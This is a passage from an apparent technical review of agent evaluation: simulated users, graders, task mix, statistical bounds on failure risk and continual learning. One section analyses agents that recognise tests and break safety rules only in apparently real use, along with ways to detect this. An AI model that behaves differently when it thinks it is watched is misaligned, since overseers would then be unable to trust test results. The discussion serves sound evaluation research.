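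Chance probably accounts for some of this pattern. A task that the agent solves 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, so the hardest group is likely to include some tasks that the agent failed by chance. Success on them would rise in a second set of runs even with the same simulated user. Zhou and colleagues largely avoid this problem by averaging each task's difficulty over all their simulators.

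An agent's success rate also depends on who its users are. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated user predicted results less accurately for the second group. Among participants over 55, the gap was almost 19 points, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. Differences between young participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria and those in the United States were smaller and not statistically significant. A company whose customers speak differently from the simulated users could therefore overestimate the agent's success, even if the simulator matched the average participant in another study.

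### Simulated users who break their instructions

A simulated user can fail to follow the benchmark's instructions, which is a more basic failure than being unlike a person. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) checked for this in an expanded version of τ-bench with 375 tasks in telecoms, airline, retail and banking. They kept the agent fixed at GPT-5.5, a more recent model than in the other two studies, and varied only the simulated user. Across seven user models, the agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, and its success rate on the airline tasks ranged from 64% to 92%.

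Seshadri and colleagues had found a range of nearly 9 points with four simulated users and GPT-4o as the agent. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, since seven models will usually produce a wider range than four, but either is large enough to reverse a comparison between agents if their developers used different simulated users. For their main results, all three studies kept the agent fixed and varied the simulated user, so they show that the score is unreliable but not how often two agents would swap ranks when tested with the same simulated user.

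In 24.4% of the agent's successful runs, the simulated user broke at least one instruction. By far the most common fault was giving information too early. For example, one simulated telecoms customer opened with his name and phone number, although the instructions told him to wait until the agent asked. The success rate was only 4 points lower on average when the user gave information too early, but 51 points lower when the user abandoned the customer's goal, which was a rarer fault.

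When the simulated user gave information too early, the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful runs. An agent trained with such users would receive full reward for conversations in which it never needed to ask for an account number. It might then do badly with a customer who writes only "my phone doesn't work". Jain and Sandhu did not train agents with the different users, so their study can't show how large this effect is. They also ran each task only once per simulated user, and they measured how well the user followed instructions, which even a very unrealistic customer could do.

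### Whether the grader agrees with the user

After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked the participants whether the agent had succeeded. Participants said it had in 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench's grader had failed and in about 67% of the runs it had passed. They judged the other 33% of passed runs unsuccessful or only partly successful. A pass was therefore almost no help in predicting whether the customer was satisfied.

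The grader and the participants disagreed on nearly half of the conversations, but this can't be seen from the overall success rates. Given the grader's pass rate of 63.6%, the figures above imply that participants accepted about 68% of all conversations. A developer who compared only these two rates would conclude that the grader was slightly strict but roughly accurate.

Both the customer and the grader can misjudge an agent. If an agent says it has issued a refund but never does, the customer leaves satisfied and complains a week later, whereas a grader that inspects the database catches the error at once. But the grader fails an agent that solves the problem in an unexpected but acceptable way. Known errors in some of τ-bench's tasks and expected answers may also explain some of the disagreement between customer and grader. Developers need both judgements, and when the two disagree, they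 also need someone who can see the database and knows the policy to review the case.

Other environments use a language model as the grader. In the retail environment by Mehta and colleagues, experts write a list of criteria for each task and a language model checks each one. The training reward is the share of criteria met, but the reported pass rate counts only runs that meet all of them. For example, if a task has ten criteria and an agent meets each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, its average reward is 0.9 but its pass rate is 35%. The average reward is closer to a customer's view if the agent missed only a polite closing line, and the pass rate is closer if it got the price wrong.

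Language-model graders also miss errors. Jain and Sandhu compared their grader's verdicts with a log of what simulated telecoms customers had done on their phones. In 23 of the 54 runs where the customer failed to carry out a required action, the grader still marked every criterion as met. Where a log of actions exists, a simple program can use it to check those actions more reliably than a model reading the conversation can.

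### The mix of tasks

A benchmark whose tasks occur in the wrong proportions gives a misleading average. Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o as both agent and user, and the success rate was 67.8% on all 115 shop tasks. On the 18 tasks they selected, it was 50% by design, because they took equal numbers from each level of difficulty. The agent, tools, user and grader were the same, so the difference came from the choice of tasks.

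Developers can adjust for this by using scores for each category. Mehta and colleagues trained the model GLM 4.6 in their retail environment and then tested it on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 long tasks across 32 applications. The trained model succeeded on 25.6% of tasks overall, but on 37.8% in data analysis and finance and 13.3% in monitoring and operations. If 80% of a firm's tasks were monitoring and 20% were data analysis, the expected success rate would be 0.8 × 13.3 + 0.2 × 37.8, or about 18%. This estimate is rough because the benchmark has only five monitoring tasks.

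The mix of tasks can also change which agent is better. Suppose one agent succeeds on 90% of refund requests and 50% of address changes, and another on 75% of both. If 70% of the benchmark's tasks are refunds and the rest are address changes, the first agent scores higher, 78% to 75%. But if refunds make up only 40% of real requests, the second does better in use, 75% to 66%.

Tasks can differ from real work in length as well as subject. Toolathlon tasks take about 20 turns on average. In a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners that Mehta and colleagues cite, 68% of deployed agents took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. A benchmark of long tasks may therefore understate how often agents succeed at the short jobs companies have given them. But companies may have chosen short jobs because agents were unreliable on long ones. If so, they will give better agents longer jobs. Developers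 who copy the present mix of work should expect to revise it as agents improve.

### Synthetic and realistic environments for training

An unrealistic environment can still train an agent well, as randomised simulators did for robots. Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case in *PhantomEnvironments*. They used simple rules to generate worlds of fictional people, with a short article about each person, and trained agents to search the articles for answers to questions such as "Who is the friend of Alice's parent?" For comparison, they trained the same four models, which had about 3 to 7 billion parameters, on an equal number of questions about real Wikipedia articles from 2018.

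Training in the fictional worlds improved every model on all six benchmarks of real-world questions. The 7B version of Qwen2.5, for example, rose from 44 to 64 on HotpotQA. Training on real articles did better on the three benchmarks that use the same 2018 edition of Wikipedia, where the 3B version averaged 56.7, compared with 52.2 after training in the fictional worlds. On three benchmarks built from later editions, the lead from training on real articles narrowed for every model and disappeared for the two Qwen models.

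The likely reason is that agents trained on real articles could answer partly from memory. Kabra and colleagues checked this with two matching sets of questions, one about real entities and the other with every name replaced by an invented one. The untrained 3B model scored 8 points higher on the real set. Training on Wikipedia widened this advantage to 11 points, and training in the fictional worlds removed it. A company that wants an agent to search its private files, which no model has memorised, might therefore be able to train it as well on fictional articles as on real ones. The study did not test private files, or models large enough to be useful for most such work.

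In the fictional worlds, Kabra and colleagues added questions with extra conditions, such as requiring that a friend's hobby be reading. The agents then learned to paste the whole question into the search tool. The question's rare details were often enough to find the right article, so the agents stopped breaking questions into steps and did worse on real questions.

Mehta and colleagues argue for realism instead. They trained GLM 4.6, a much larger model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks in their simulated retailer. Its pass rate on 150 held-out tasks there rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. The model also improved on outside benchmarks, from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon and from 68.7% to 76.1% on the retail part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. This is good evidence that training in one detailed environment can help in others. But the researchers did not train the model in a less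 realistic environment for comparison, which they say remains to be done, so the evidence that realism caused the improvement is weak. They also work for the company that makes the environment. The customers in τ²-bench are simulated, so that result may overstate the improvement with real people.

A language model can also stand in for the tools, reading the agent's commands and writing plausible responses, which saves the work of programming an office suite or a shop. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) used o4-mini in this way to train a 7B model on office tasks. The agent succeeded on 64.7% of tasks that required two applications and 34.5% of those that required three, compared with 60.8% and 28.6% for an agent trained in the benchmark's own software. Li and colleagues credit the simulator's fuller error messages. Where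 the benchmark's software reported only that a command had failed, the simulator might explain that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. Such messages can help an agent learn even if real office software never gives them.

However, the responses may be helpful without being correct. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the current state of an environment, a command and the program code that would carry it out, and asked them to predict the response and the new state. When the command changed nothing, the models got the state right at least 97% of the time. When it changed something, they got the whole state right only 10% to 23% of the time. For four of the models, when there were three or more changes and the predicted state was wrong, the response still exactly matched the real one 50% to 64% of the time.

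Suppose a simulated shop confirms that it has cancelled an order but doesn't add the refund to the customer's balance. The agent sees a normal confirmation, and a grader that checks the balance then fails the agent for the simulator's error. If the simulator handles each change correctly 23% of the time, independently of the others, a task with three changes ends in the correct state about 1% of the time. These figures are probably too low for the best current simulators, because Liu and colleagues ran the models without extended reasoning for the main results, required every field to match, and included fields such as time stamps that no model could predict. The hardest groups also contained few examples. Still, a language model is a risky substitute for a database when the grade depends on the final state. A small program can store the orders and balances instead, while the language model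 writes the messages.

The failures in BabyAI, in the fictional worlds and with over-helpful users all occurred because the environment let the agent succeed without a skill that it would need elsewhere: working out which actions are valid, breaking a question into steps, or asking for missing information. An environment's realism does not determine whether it has this flaw. Customers in a detailed simulated shop may volunteer too much information, while a crude fictional world may still force an agent to search step by step. A useful check before training is to list the skills that deployment requires and try to solve the training tasks without each of them.

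### When the agent can tell a test from real use

Everything so far assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in use. Its parameters are the same in both, but its actions depend on what it observes, and a test may look different from real use. If the agent responds to that difference, a test measures how it behaves when it appears to be under test. The agent need not intend to deceive. It may have learned in training that extra caution earns more reward in certain kinds of conversation.

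Simulated users are one source of clues. GPT-4o, for example, sent far fewer short messages than people did. At the rates Zhou and colleagues measured, and if messages were independent, five messages in a row would include no short one in 95% of conversations with GPT-4o and 18% with people. Seeing five such messages would therefore multiply the odds that the user is simulated by about five, based on length alone. Invented company names, unusually tidy files and tasks that end as soon as the database is correct could add to the evidence.

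The rule for changed frequencies shows how much this can matter. Let a be the share of tests that the agent takes for tests, and b the share of real cases that it mistakes for tests. Suppose it breaks a safety rule with probability u when a situation seems real and never when it seems to be a test. Then

rate in tests = (1 − a) · u, and rate in use = (1 − b) · u

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of the cases it believes are real and never in those it believes are tests. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of real cases for tests, it breaks the rule in 0.2% of tests and 1.9% of real cases, more than nine times as often. Running more tests would only measure the 0.2% more precisely. If the agent recognised every test, it would never break the rule during testing, and the results would place no limit on how often it does so in real use.

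If an agent recognises a test but acts as it would in real use, the results still hold, just as the colour of the walls was harmless for a robot that ignored it. Developers therefore have to measure how much recognition changes the agent's behaviour, as well as how often it occurs. With users' permission, they can replay real conversations up to the point where the agent has to act, add or remove clues such as an artificial company name, and see whether its choices change. Asking the agent whether it thinks it is in a test, or reading its written reasoning for such remarks, gives less certain evidence, because an agent may respond to a clue without mentioning it, or mention it only because it was asked.

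### Testing one part at a time

Errors in different parts of an environment can cancel out. If easy simulated users raise the success rate by ten points and an overly strict grader lowers it by ten, the rate matches reality by accident, and correcting only the grader would make it less accurate. It is therefore best to replace one part at a time with its real counterpart and keep the others fixed.

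1. **Tools.** Record how the real tools respond to a few hundred commands, including invalid ones, and send the same commands to the training environment from the same starting state. Compare the state afterwards as well as the message. Check that cut-off results, delays and unhelpful errors occur about as often as in reality.
2. **Data.** Replace the names and facts in the files with invented ones and run the agent again. If its score falls, it was relying partly on memory, which won't help with private or recent data.
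3. **Tasks.** Take a random sample of real requests, sort them by subject, length and difficulty, and recalculate the benchmark score with those proportions. Write new tasks for any common category that has fewer than a few dozen.
4. **Users.** Have real users attempt a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and level of difficulty. Include the dialects and age groups of the actual customers. Run at least two agents, to find out whether their order changes as well as their scores.
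5. **Grader.** Ask users and an expert with access to the records to judge a sample of passed runs and a sample of failed ones. If the true agreement is near 70%, about 84 runs in each sample give a standard error of 5 percentage points.
6. **Shortcuts.** Remove one convenience at a time, such as a list of valid actions, a detailed error message or a customer who volunteers an account number. A sharp fall in the score identifies a skill that the agent has not learned.
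7. **Signs of a test.** Compare the agent's actions on real requests with its actions on the same requests inside the test environment. If they differ when the tools, data and user's messages are the same, look for the clue that remains and remove it before relying on the test results.

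## Bounding the risk of failure in an environment not yet seen

Testing a policy, even in an accurate environment, shows only how it does in the conditions that engineers tried. They also need to know its violation risk, the probability that its return falls below the required level J in a newly drawn context. They can put an upper limit on this risk by testing the policy in enough randomly drawn contexts.

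### What counts as one draw

Suppose an operator plans to install the warehouse robot in hundreds of buildings and has tested it in one, where it made 1,000 deliveries without a failure. These deliveries are strong evidence about that building but very weak evidence about the others, because they amount to a sample of only one building. If the robot fell short in half of all buildings, the operator would still have had an even chance of testing it in a good one, where further deliveries would have kept succeeding.

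The claim determines what counts as one draw. If the robot will only work in this building, each context is a combination of floor and load that it meets there, and the operator can draw hundreds of them without leaving. Repeating a combination improves the estimate of the policy's success rate in that context but doesn't add a draw.

### The bound when every test succeeds

Suppose the policy reaches the required return in all N environments, each drawn independently from the deployment distribution. A policy with violation risk ε passes in any one environment with probability 1 − ε, and in all of them with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. Setting this equal to a small number d and solving for ε gives the zero-failure bound:

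violation risk ≤ 1 − d^(1/N), with confidence 1 − d

With 300 environments and 99% confidence, the limit is 1.5%. With one environment and 95% confidence, it is 95%, which is all the thousand deliveries establish about new buildings. The confidence level describes the test procedure, not the probability that this particular policy's risk is below the limit. At 99% confidence, a policy whose risk is above the limit would pass at most one such test in a hundred.

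The table gives the number of environments needed if the policy passes in every one.

| Violation risk to show | At 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 149 | 228 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 459 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more environments, while making the bound on the risk ten times smaller takes ten times as many. Random testing therefore works well when a 2% risk of failure is tolerable, but poorly for bounding the risk of rare disasters.

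If the engineers allow one failure, they need 236 environments instead of 149 to show a risk below 2% at 95% confidence. They have to decide whether to allow it before testing starts. If they plan for 149, see one failure and then add 87 more environments, a policy with a risk of exactly 2% can pass with either no failures in 149 or one in 236, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.5%. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) advises writing down the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting conditions before the first run. Engineers who want to stop early need a test designed for it. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents such a test for comparing two robot policies. It needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard methods with a fixed number.

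### When each environment is itself uncertain

The zero-failure bound assumes that engineers know whether the policy reached the required return in each environment, but they usually have only a limited number of runs there. Suppose the robot makes one delivery on each of 300 floors and all succeed. At 99% confidence, its average failure rate is at most 1.5%. A floor violates J = 0.95 when its failure rate exceeds 5%, so the robot could have that average by failing slightly more than 5% of the time on about 30% of floors and never on the others. The test therefore limits the violation risk only to about 30%.

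Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, combine both kinds of uncertainty in one guarantee. Their main example is a drone that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The wind differs from day to day, so each day is an environment and each flight is a trajectory through it. The method has six steps:

1. Sample the environments and split them into a training set and a verification set. Most of the experiments used 300 of each.
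2. Train a policy on the training set by any method.
3. In each verification environment, record trajectories and use them to learn an interval MDP, in which each transition probability is known only to lie within a range.
4. Calculate the policy's value in each interval MDP under the least favourable probabilities within the ranges. This is a lower bound on its true value there.
5. Take the smallest of these lower bounds as the guaranteed performance.
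6. Use scenario optimisation to bound the probability that the policy does worse than this in a new environment.

The ranges in step 3 come from counting how often each outcome occurred. If an action led to a skid in 300 of 10,000 tries, the estimated probability is 3%. In an environment with 100 unknown transitions, Schnitzer and colleagues' settings would turn this into a range from 2.3% to 4.0%. The range is wide because all 100 ranges must contain their true probabilities at once, with a probability of at least 99.99%. More trajectories narrow the ranges, which brings the guaranteed performance closer to the true performance.

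Scenario optimisation bounds the probability that a decision satisfying a random sample of constraints will violate a new one. Here the decision is a single number, the guaranteed performance, and each environment adds the constraint that this number be no higher than the policy's value there. The bound holds even though the engineers choose the number after seeing the results. If the sample includes any of the worst-performing 1.5% of all environments, the smallest value in the sample is low enough to keep the violation risk within 1.5%. The risk can exceed 1.5% only if all 300 draws miss that group, which again has probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, or about 1%.

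That calculation treats the values as known. Each lower bound has a 0.01% chance of being wrong, so the probability that all 300 are right is only 97%, too low for a 99% guarantee. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore allow for a few wrong bounds by treating them as possible failures. Their formula gives a risk bound of about 2.2% when allowing for one wrong bound and about 2.8% when allowing for two. They report 2.7%, so they seem to have allowed for two.

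The actual violation risk was then measured in 1,000 new environments for each benchmark. Dropping the worst five or ten verification environments before step 5 can raise the guaranteed performance, but it also raises the risk bound.

| Benchmark | All kept: bound, measured | Worst 5 dropped: bound, measured | Worst 10 dropped: bound, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 2.7%, 0.3% | 5.2%, 2.3% | 7.5%, 5.7% |
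| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.7%, 0.4% | 5.2%, 1.7% | 7.5%, 4.6% |
| Vehicle with unreliable radio | 2.7%, 0.4% | 5.2%, 1.8% | 7.5%, 3.3% |
| Betting game | 2.7%, 0.5% | 5.2%, 1.6% | 7.5%, 2.6% |
| Chain of states | 2.7%, 0.2% | 5.2%, 3.2% | 7.5%, 5.4% |
| Firewire protocol (150 environments) | 5.5%, 0.4% | 10.3%, 3.9% | 14.6%, 8.1% |

The measured risks are far below the bounds, mostly because the bounds have to hold for unlucky samples too. A new environment is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with the 300 old ones, so its average chance of coming last is 1 in 301, or 0.33%. The measured risks of 0.2% to 0.5% are close to that. Anyone who drops environments should decide how many in advance, because choosing the number after seeing the results adds another chance of error.

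For the drone, the guaranteed success rate was 71.0%, while the true rate in the worst of the sampled environments was 71.1%. Estimation therefore lowered the guarantee by only about 0.1 percentage points, but it took up to a million trajectories in each environment. A robot that needs three minutes per delivery would take almost six years to collect that many on a single floor. Engineers can realistically do this only in a simulator, in which case the guarantee applies to simulated environments.

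A valid guarantee can also be useless. On the vehicle benchmark, the two training methods produced policies with guaranteed success rates of 77.7% and 0.02%. Both policies had a risk bound of 2.7%, because the bound depends on the number of verification environments and the confidence levels, not on the quality of the policy.

### Bounding the average without a separate test set

When there are few environments, holding back half of them leaves little to train on. Rickard and colleagues apply scenario theory to the same sampled environments they use to compute the policy, but they need to know each environment's transition probabilities exactly. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) also uses every environment for training, and only requires running the policy in each one and recording its cost on a scale from 0 to 1.

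"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". Before seeing any environments, the engineers choose a probability distribution P₀ over policies. Training replaces it with another distribution, P, and the robot uses a policy drawn from P. With confidence 1 − d,

average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in training + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N / d)) / (2N) )

KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the distribution. If P₀ spreads its probability evenly over 50 policies and training puts all of it on one, the divergence is ln 50, or 3.9. With 1,000 environments and 99% confidence, the penalty is then 8 percentage points. The penalty is smaller if training changes the distribution less, so the method trains the policy to minimise the whole right-hand side.

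Majumdar and colleagues tested this on a simulated ground robot that had to steer between cylinders, with 50 steering rules to choose from. They reported a somewhat tighter version of the bound, at 99% confidence, and estimated the true collision rate from 100,000 new obstacle courses.

| Training environments | Bound on collision rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
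| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

A bound of 17.8% from only 100 environments is impressive, given that the same environments were also used for training. If another 1,000 courses were available just for testing, and the robot collided in 88 of them, the upper limit on the collision rate would be about 11%. The two approaches therefore give similar bounds at that size, and PAC-Bayes control needs half as many environments in total.

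However, the method limits the average cost, not the risk of a violation, and the average can be low even if the robot always collides on some courses. In addition, the bound applies to a policy drawn at random from P, so engineers who choose a particular policy from P lose the guarantee unless they test that policy separately.

Majumdar and colleagues also trained policies for a small drone on 1,000 simulated courses and obtained a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. This is consistent with the guarantee, but from 20 flights alone one could conclude only, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is above about 72%.

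### What a few real trials can establish

Vincent and colleagues calculate such limits for robots that learned from demonstrations, using the smallest possible number of trials. They assume only that the trials are independent and that conditions stay the same between them. In one experiment, a robot arm had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. When none of the other objects on the table were red, it succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, so its success rate was at least 64.1% with 95% confidence. With a second red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, and the lower limit was 3.5%.

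A raw success rate of 76% is as likely to be too high as too low, so the lower limit is a safer basis for a promise to a customer. That limit applies only to the setting where the trials took place. All 50 trials used the same task and the same kind of scene, so they do not bound the failure rate in other kitchens. To make a claim about kitchens in general, the engineers would have to sample kitchens. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) treats environments as the unit of sampling and combines a few real tests with many simulated ones to estimate average performance.

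Setting separate limits for several conditions requires a further correction. If engineers certify the robot on 20 kinds of floor, each at 95% confidence, they should expect one of the 20 certificates to be wrong if the robot is no better than the limit on any floor. To have 95% confidence in all 20 together, they need 99.75% confidence in each. The number of deliveries without failure needed to show a failure rate below 5% then rises from 59 to 117 for each kind of floor. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies reinforcement learning policies under several levels of noise, also requires its guarantees to hold jointly.

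### Searching for rare failures

Engineers can search deliberately for very rare failures instead of waiting for them to turn up. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. After about 300,000 training episodes, a typical agent still fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a random test of 50,000 episodes would more likely than not find no falls.

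The method uses falls by earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often, to train a neural network to predict the chance of failure from each starting position. The tester then draws many starting positions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. In the typical case this took 33 episodes instead of 110,000. For a simulated racing car, it took 5 instead of 1,000. The method depends on the finished agent failing in similar ways to the earlier versions. If training has removed the old faults and introduced a new one, the predictions may identify the wrong starting positions as risky.

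A failure found this way shows that the policy can fail, but not how often it will. Testers estimate the rate with importance sampling, which weights each result by its context's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in the test. Suppose the warehouse robot passes the ledge on 1% of deliveries, and the engineers include the ledge in half of their test deliveries. In 2,000 test deliveries the robot falls 10 times, always at the ledge. Each fall has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.02 / 2,000, or one in 10,000. An ordinary test of 2,000 deliveries would probably have found no falls.

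On the humanoid task, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing. Estimation took far more episodes than finding the first failure because the test has to sample every important kind of failure. If the robot also falls on a ramp that the engineers never test, the estimate is too low, and they can't tell from the results. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates very low error rates in language models, limits this danger by drawing some of the tests from the deployment distribution. If half the tests are drawn this way, every context is at least half as common in the test as in deployment, so no weight exceeds 2.

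Searches can also expose faults in mature commercial systems. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a self-driving truck's planning software in simulation. They added errors to the truck's estimate of a nearby vehicle's position as that vehicle cut in ahead. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs with random errors, but one search method produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs and another in 3.1%.

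These results are compatible because having no collisions in 2,000 runs shows, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below 0.15% under the assumed errors, which leaves room for many dangerous combinations. The 94.6% measures how well the search works and is not a crash rate. That search also tended to find the same kind of collision repeatedly, while the slower method found more varied and more probable ones. Four of the slower method's nine collisions were unavoidable given the truck's brakes. Warner and colleagues set the errors at the largest size a sensor specification would permit, so a sensor that meets the specification should cause fewer collisions.

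Engineers who want to repair a policy need examples of many different failures more than they need a precise failure rate. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) presents a search designed to find such examples, using simulations that are easy to run to guide a few tests that are harder to run. A search that finds no failures does not by itself bound the risk of failure, because it may have missed the conditions that cause failures.

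### The same distribution in testing and deployment

Every bound on a rate in this section assumes that the test environments are drawn from the deployment distribution, or that engineers know how to reweight them to match it. If all 300 floors come from a dry summer, a limit of 1.5% applies only to dry summers. Adding more floors from the same summer would lower the limit but would not make it more relevant to winter. If some contexts are up to four times as common in deployment as in the test, the rule for changed frequencies raises the limit to 6%. The limit depends on how accurately the engineers describe deployment, and it no longer applies when conditions change.

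One version of PAC-Bayes control allows for a limited change between the training and deployment environments. Majumdar and colleagues trained the ground robot among mostly small obstacles and assumed that the deployment distribution differed from the training distribution by a KL divergence of at most 0.082. With 5,000 training environments, this assumption lowered the guaranteed success rate from 93.0% to 80.3%. The robot actually succeeded on 91.8% of courses with larger obstacles. Engineers still have to justify the limit of 0.082, and they cannot derive it from the training data.

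The draws must also be independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. If 300 floors come from only ten buildings and the floors in each building are nearly identical, the sample is closer to ten draws than to 300. With no failures in ten draws, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation risk is 26%, compared with 1% for 300 draws. Taking one floor from each of 300 buildings avoids the problem.

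### Why test environments wear out

The bounds also assume that the engineers chose the policy before looking at the test results. Suppose they have 20 candidates, each with a violation risk of 2%, and test them all in the same 149 environments. Each candidate has a 5% chance of passing in all of them. If the candidates' failures are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. The engineers would then deploy that policy and wrongly report, with 95% confidence, that its risk is below 2%.

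For a list of candidates fixed in advance, the correction is to divide d by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, d falls from 0.05 to 0.0025 and the number of environments needed rises from 149 to 297. With 1,000 candidates it rises to 491, so comparing many policies is feasible. The same correction may apply to the results of Schnitzer and colleagues, who report the best of the policies they trained for each benchmark. If they used the verification environments to choose among five training methods, for example, the confidence would be at least 95% instead of 99%.

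The correction fails when engineers use the test results to change the policy. If the robot skids on floor 83, they may retrain it until it passes there and then run the same test again. After enough rounds, the 149 floors are in effect training floors, and passing on them is only weak evidence that the robot will pass on others.

Random testing may also fail to distinguish between the candidates. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 had not failed once by the end of the random tests. Their directed search separated them, and the version it selected was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing chose. Engineers can use searches and repeated tests freely while they develop a policy, provided they keep a separate set of environments for the final test. If the policy fails that test and they change it, they need new environments for the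 next final test.

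## Deciding whether the agent should keep learning after deployment

A bound on violation risk no longer holds once traffic wears the warehouse floor smooth or customers order heavier goods. An agent that keeps learning may keep up with such changes, but its policy then changes too, and engineers no longer have test results for the version in use. Some researchers still argue that most deployed agents should learn for as long as they run.

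### What it means never to stop learning

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al., 2023) defines a reinforcement learning problem as continual if the best agents never stop learning. The definition uses a set of policies called a basis, such as all the policies a particular neural network can produce with different weights. A learning rule picks a member of the basis after each new experience, as gradient descent picks new weights. An agent stops learning if, from some point on, it acts exactly as one member of the basis would, whatever happens next. An agent is a continual learner if no possible course of events leads to such a point.

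Whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on the basis. Suppose an agent follows the rule "repeat what worked, otherwise switch" and the basis has two members, "always A" and "always B". If the better action keeps changing, the agent never settles on either member, so it is a continual learner. If the basis also includes the rule itself, the agent matches a member from the start and never learns. Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from a special case, every continual problem stops being continual under some other basis. They argue that the choice of basis is not arbitrary in practice, because hardware limits which networks engineers can build.

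That rule is itself a memory-based fixed policy, so "never stops learning" in this sense covers such policies as well as agents that update their parameters. We therefore can't decide which of the two to deploy from the definition alone.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the definition with an agent in a grid whose walls and rewards change. The grid has ten versions, and at each step it has a 0.1% chance of switching to another version, which the agent can't observe directly. They compared two forms of Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. One kept a constant step size of 0.1, and the other gradually reduced its step size to zero. Over 250 runs, the agent with the constant step size earned more reward on average, a result they call unsurprising.

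At a step size of 0.1, 22 updates close 90% of the gap between an old value and a new one. Each version of the grid lasts 1,000 steps on average, so the agent had time to relearn. But it had no memory, so it had to relearn even versions it had already mastered. A memory-based policy trained on all ten versions might recognise the current one from its walls and need no updates, but the experiment did not include such a policy.

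### Whether the world is too big for a fixed policy

The main theoretical reason to expect that agents should keep learning is the big world hypothesis (Javed and Sutton, 2024). It holds that the world is far more complex than anything an agent can represent, so a good agent keeps adjusting to the part of the world it is in. For example, a robot whose network is too small to store good behaviour for 50 halls may do better by retuning itself to each hall it enters, even if the halls never change.

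Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, define a big world by how much an agent gains from greater capacity. Let c be the amount of information about the past that the agent can carry, and L(c) the lowest prediction error it can achieve. In a big world, the error falls only as a power of the capacity:

L(c) is proportional to 1/cᵏ, for some k > 0

At k = 1, cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times the capacity, however large the agent already is.

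Kumar and colleagues concede that limited capacity does not always make continual learning worthwhile. If every part of the past is equally informative about the future, an agent gains nothing by replacing old information with new. Someone who can remember only 100 tosses of a biased coin predicts the next toss as well from the first 100 as from the latest 100. Kumar and colleagues consider such environments unrealistic, but the example shows that the big world hypothesis supports continual learning only if recent experience predicts the near future better than older experience does.

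Whether a world is big also depends on the agent. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) studies a decision-maker whose problem and memory grow together. If memory grows faster than the problem's complexity, the best achievable loss falls to zero. Otherwise the world is big and, under a further assumption, performance eventually gets worse even though total memory keeps growing. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts the big world hypothesis with the idea that deep networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If that idea is right, a fixed policy will be able to handle more of the world as networks grow.

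Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, try to derive the limit on capacity instead of assuming it. They model the agent as a program that runs inside its environment, which is itself a computer powerful enough to run any program. The agent occupies only a finite part of that computer, so there are always behaviours it can't produce. They then prove that an agent with a particular objective does worse than it could if it stops learning. The objective, called interactivity, is

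K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. It is high when the agent's behaviour is complex but predictable from its past.

The proof does not extend to ordinary rewards. The version of interactivity that Lewandowski and colleagues can compute measures how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors compared with a frozen predictor, so an agent whose predictor stops changing scores zero by definition. The theorem does not imply that a robot rewarded for delivering bins would deliver fewer if it stopped learning. Continued updating can also fail. In their experiments, deep networks with a standard nonlinearity soon lost the ability to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks kept it.

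### The argument for learning in deployment

Behdin and colleagues apply these ideas to what they call measurable deployment, in which the agent lacks the capacity or resources to find an optimal policy but still receives a trustworthy reward. Their argument has four steps:

1. The world is too complex and changes in too many ways (the four sources of change described earlier) for any policy within the agent's reach to be best in every situation it will meet.
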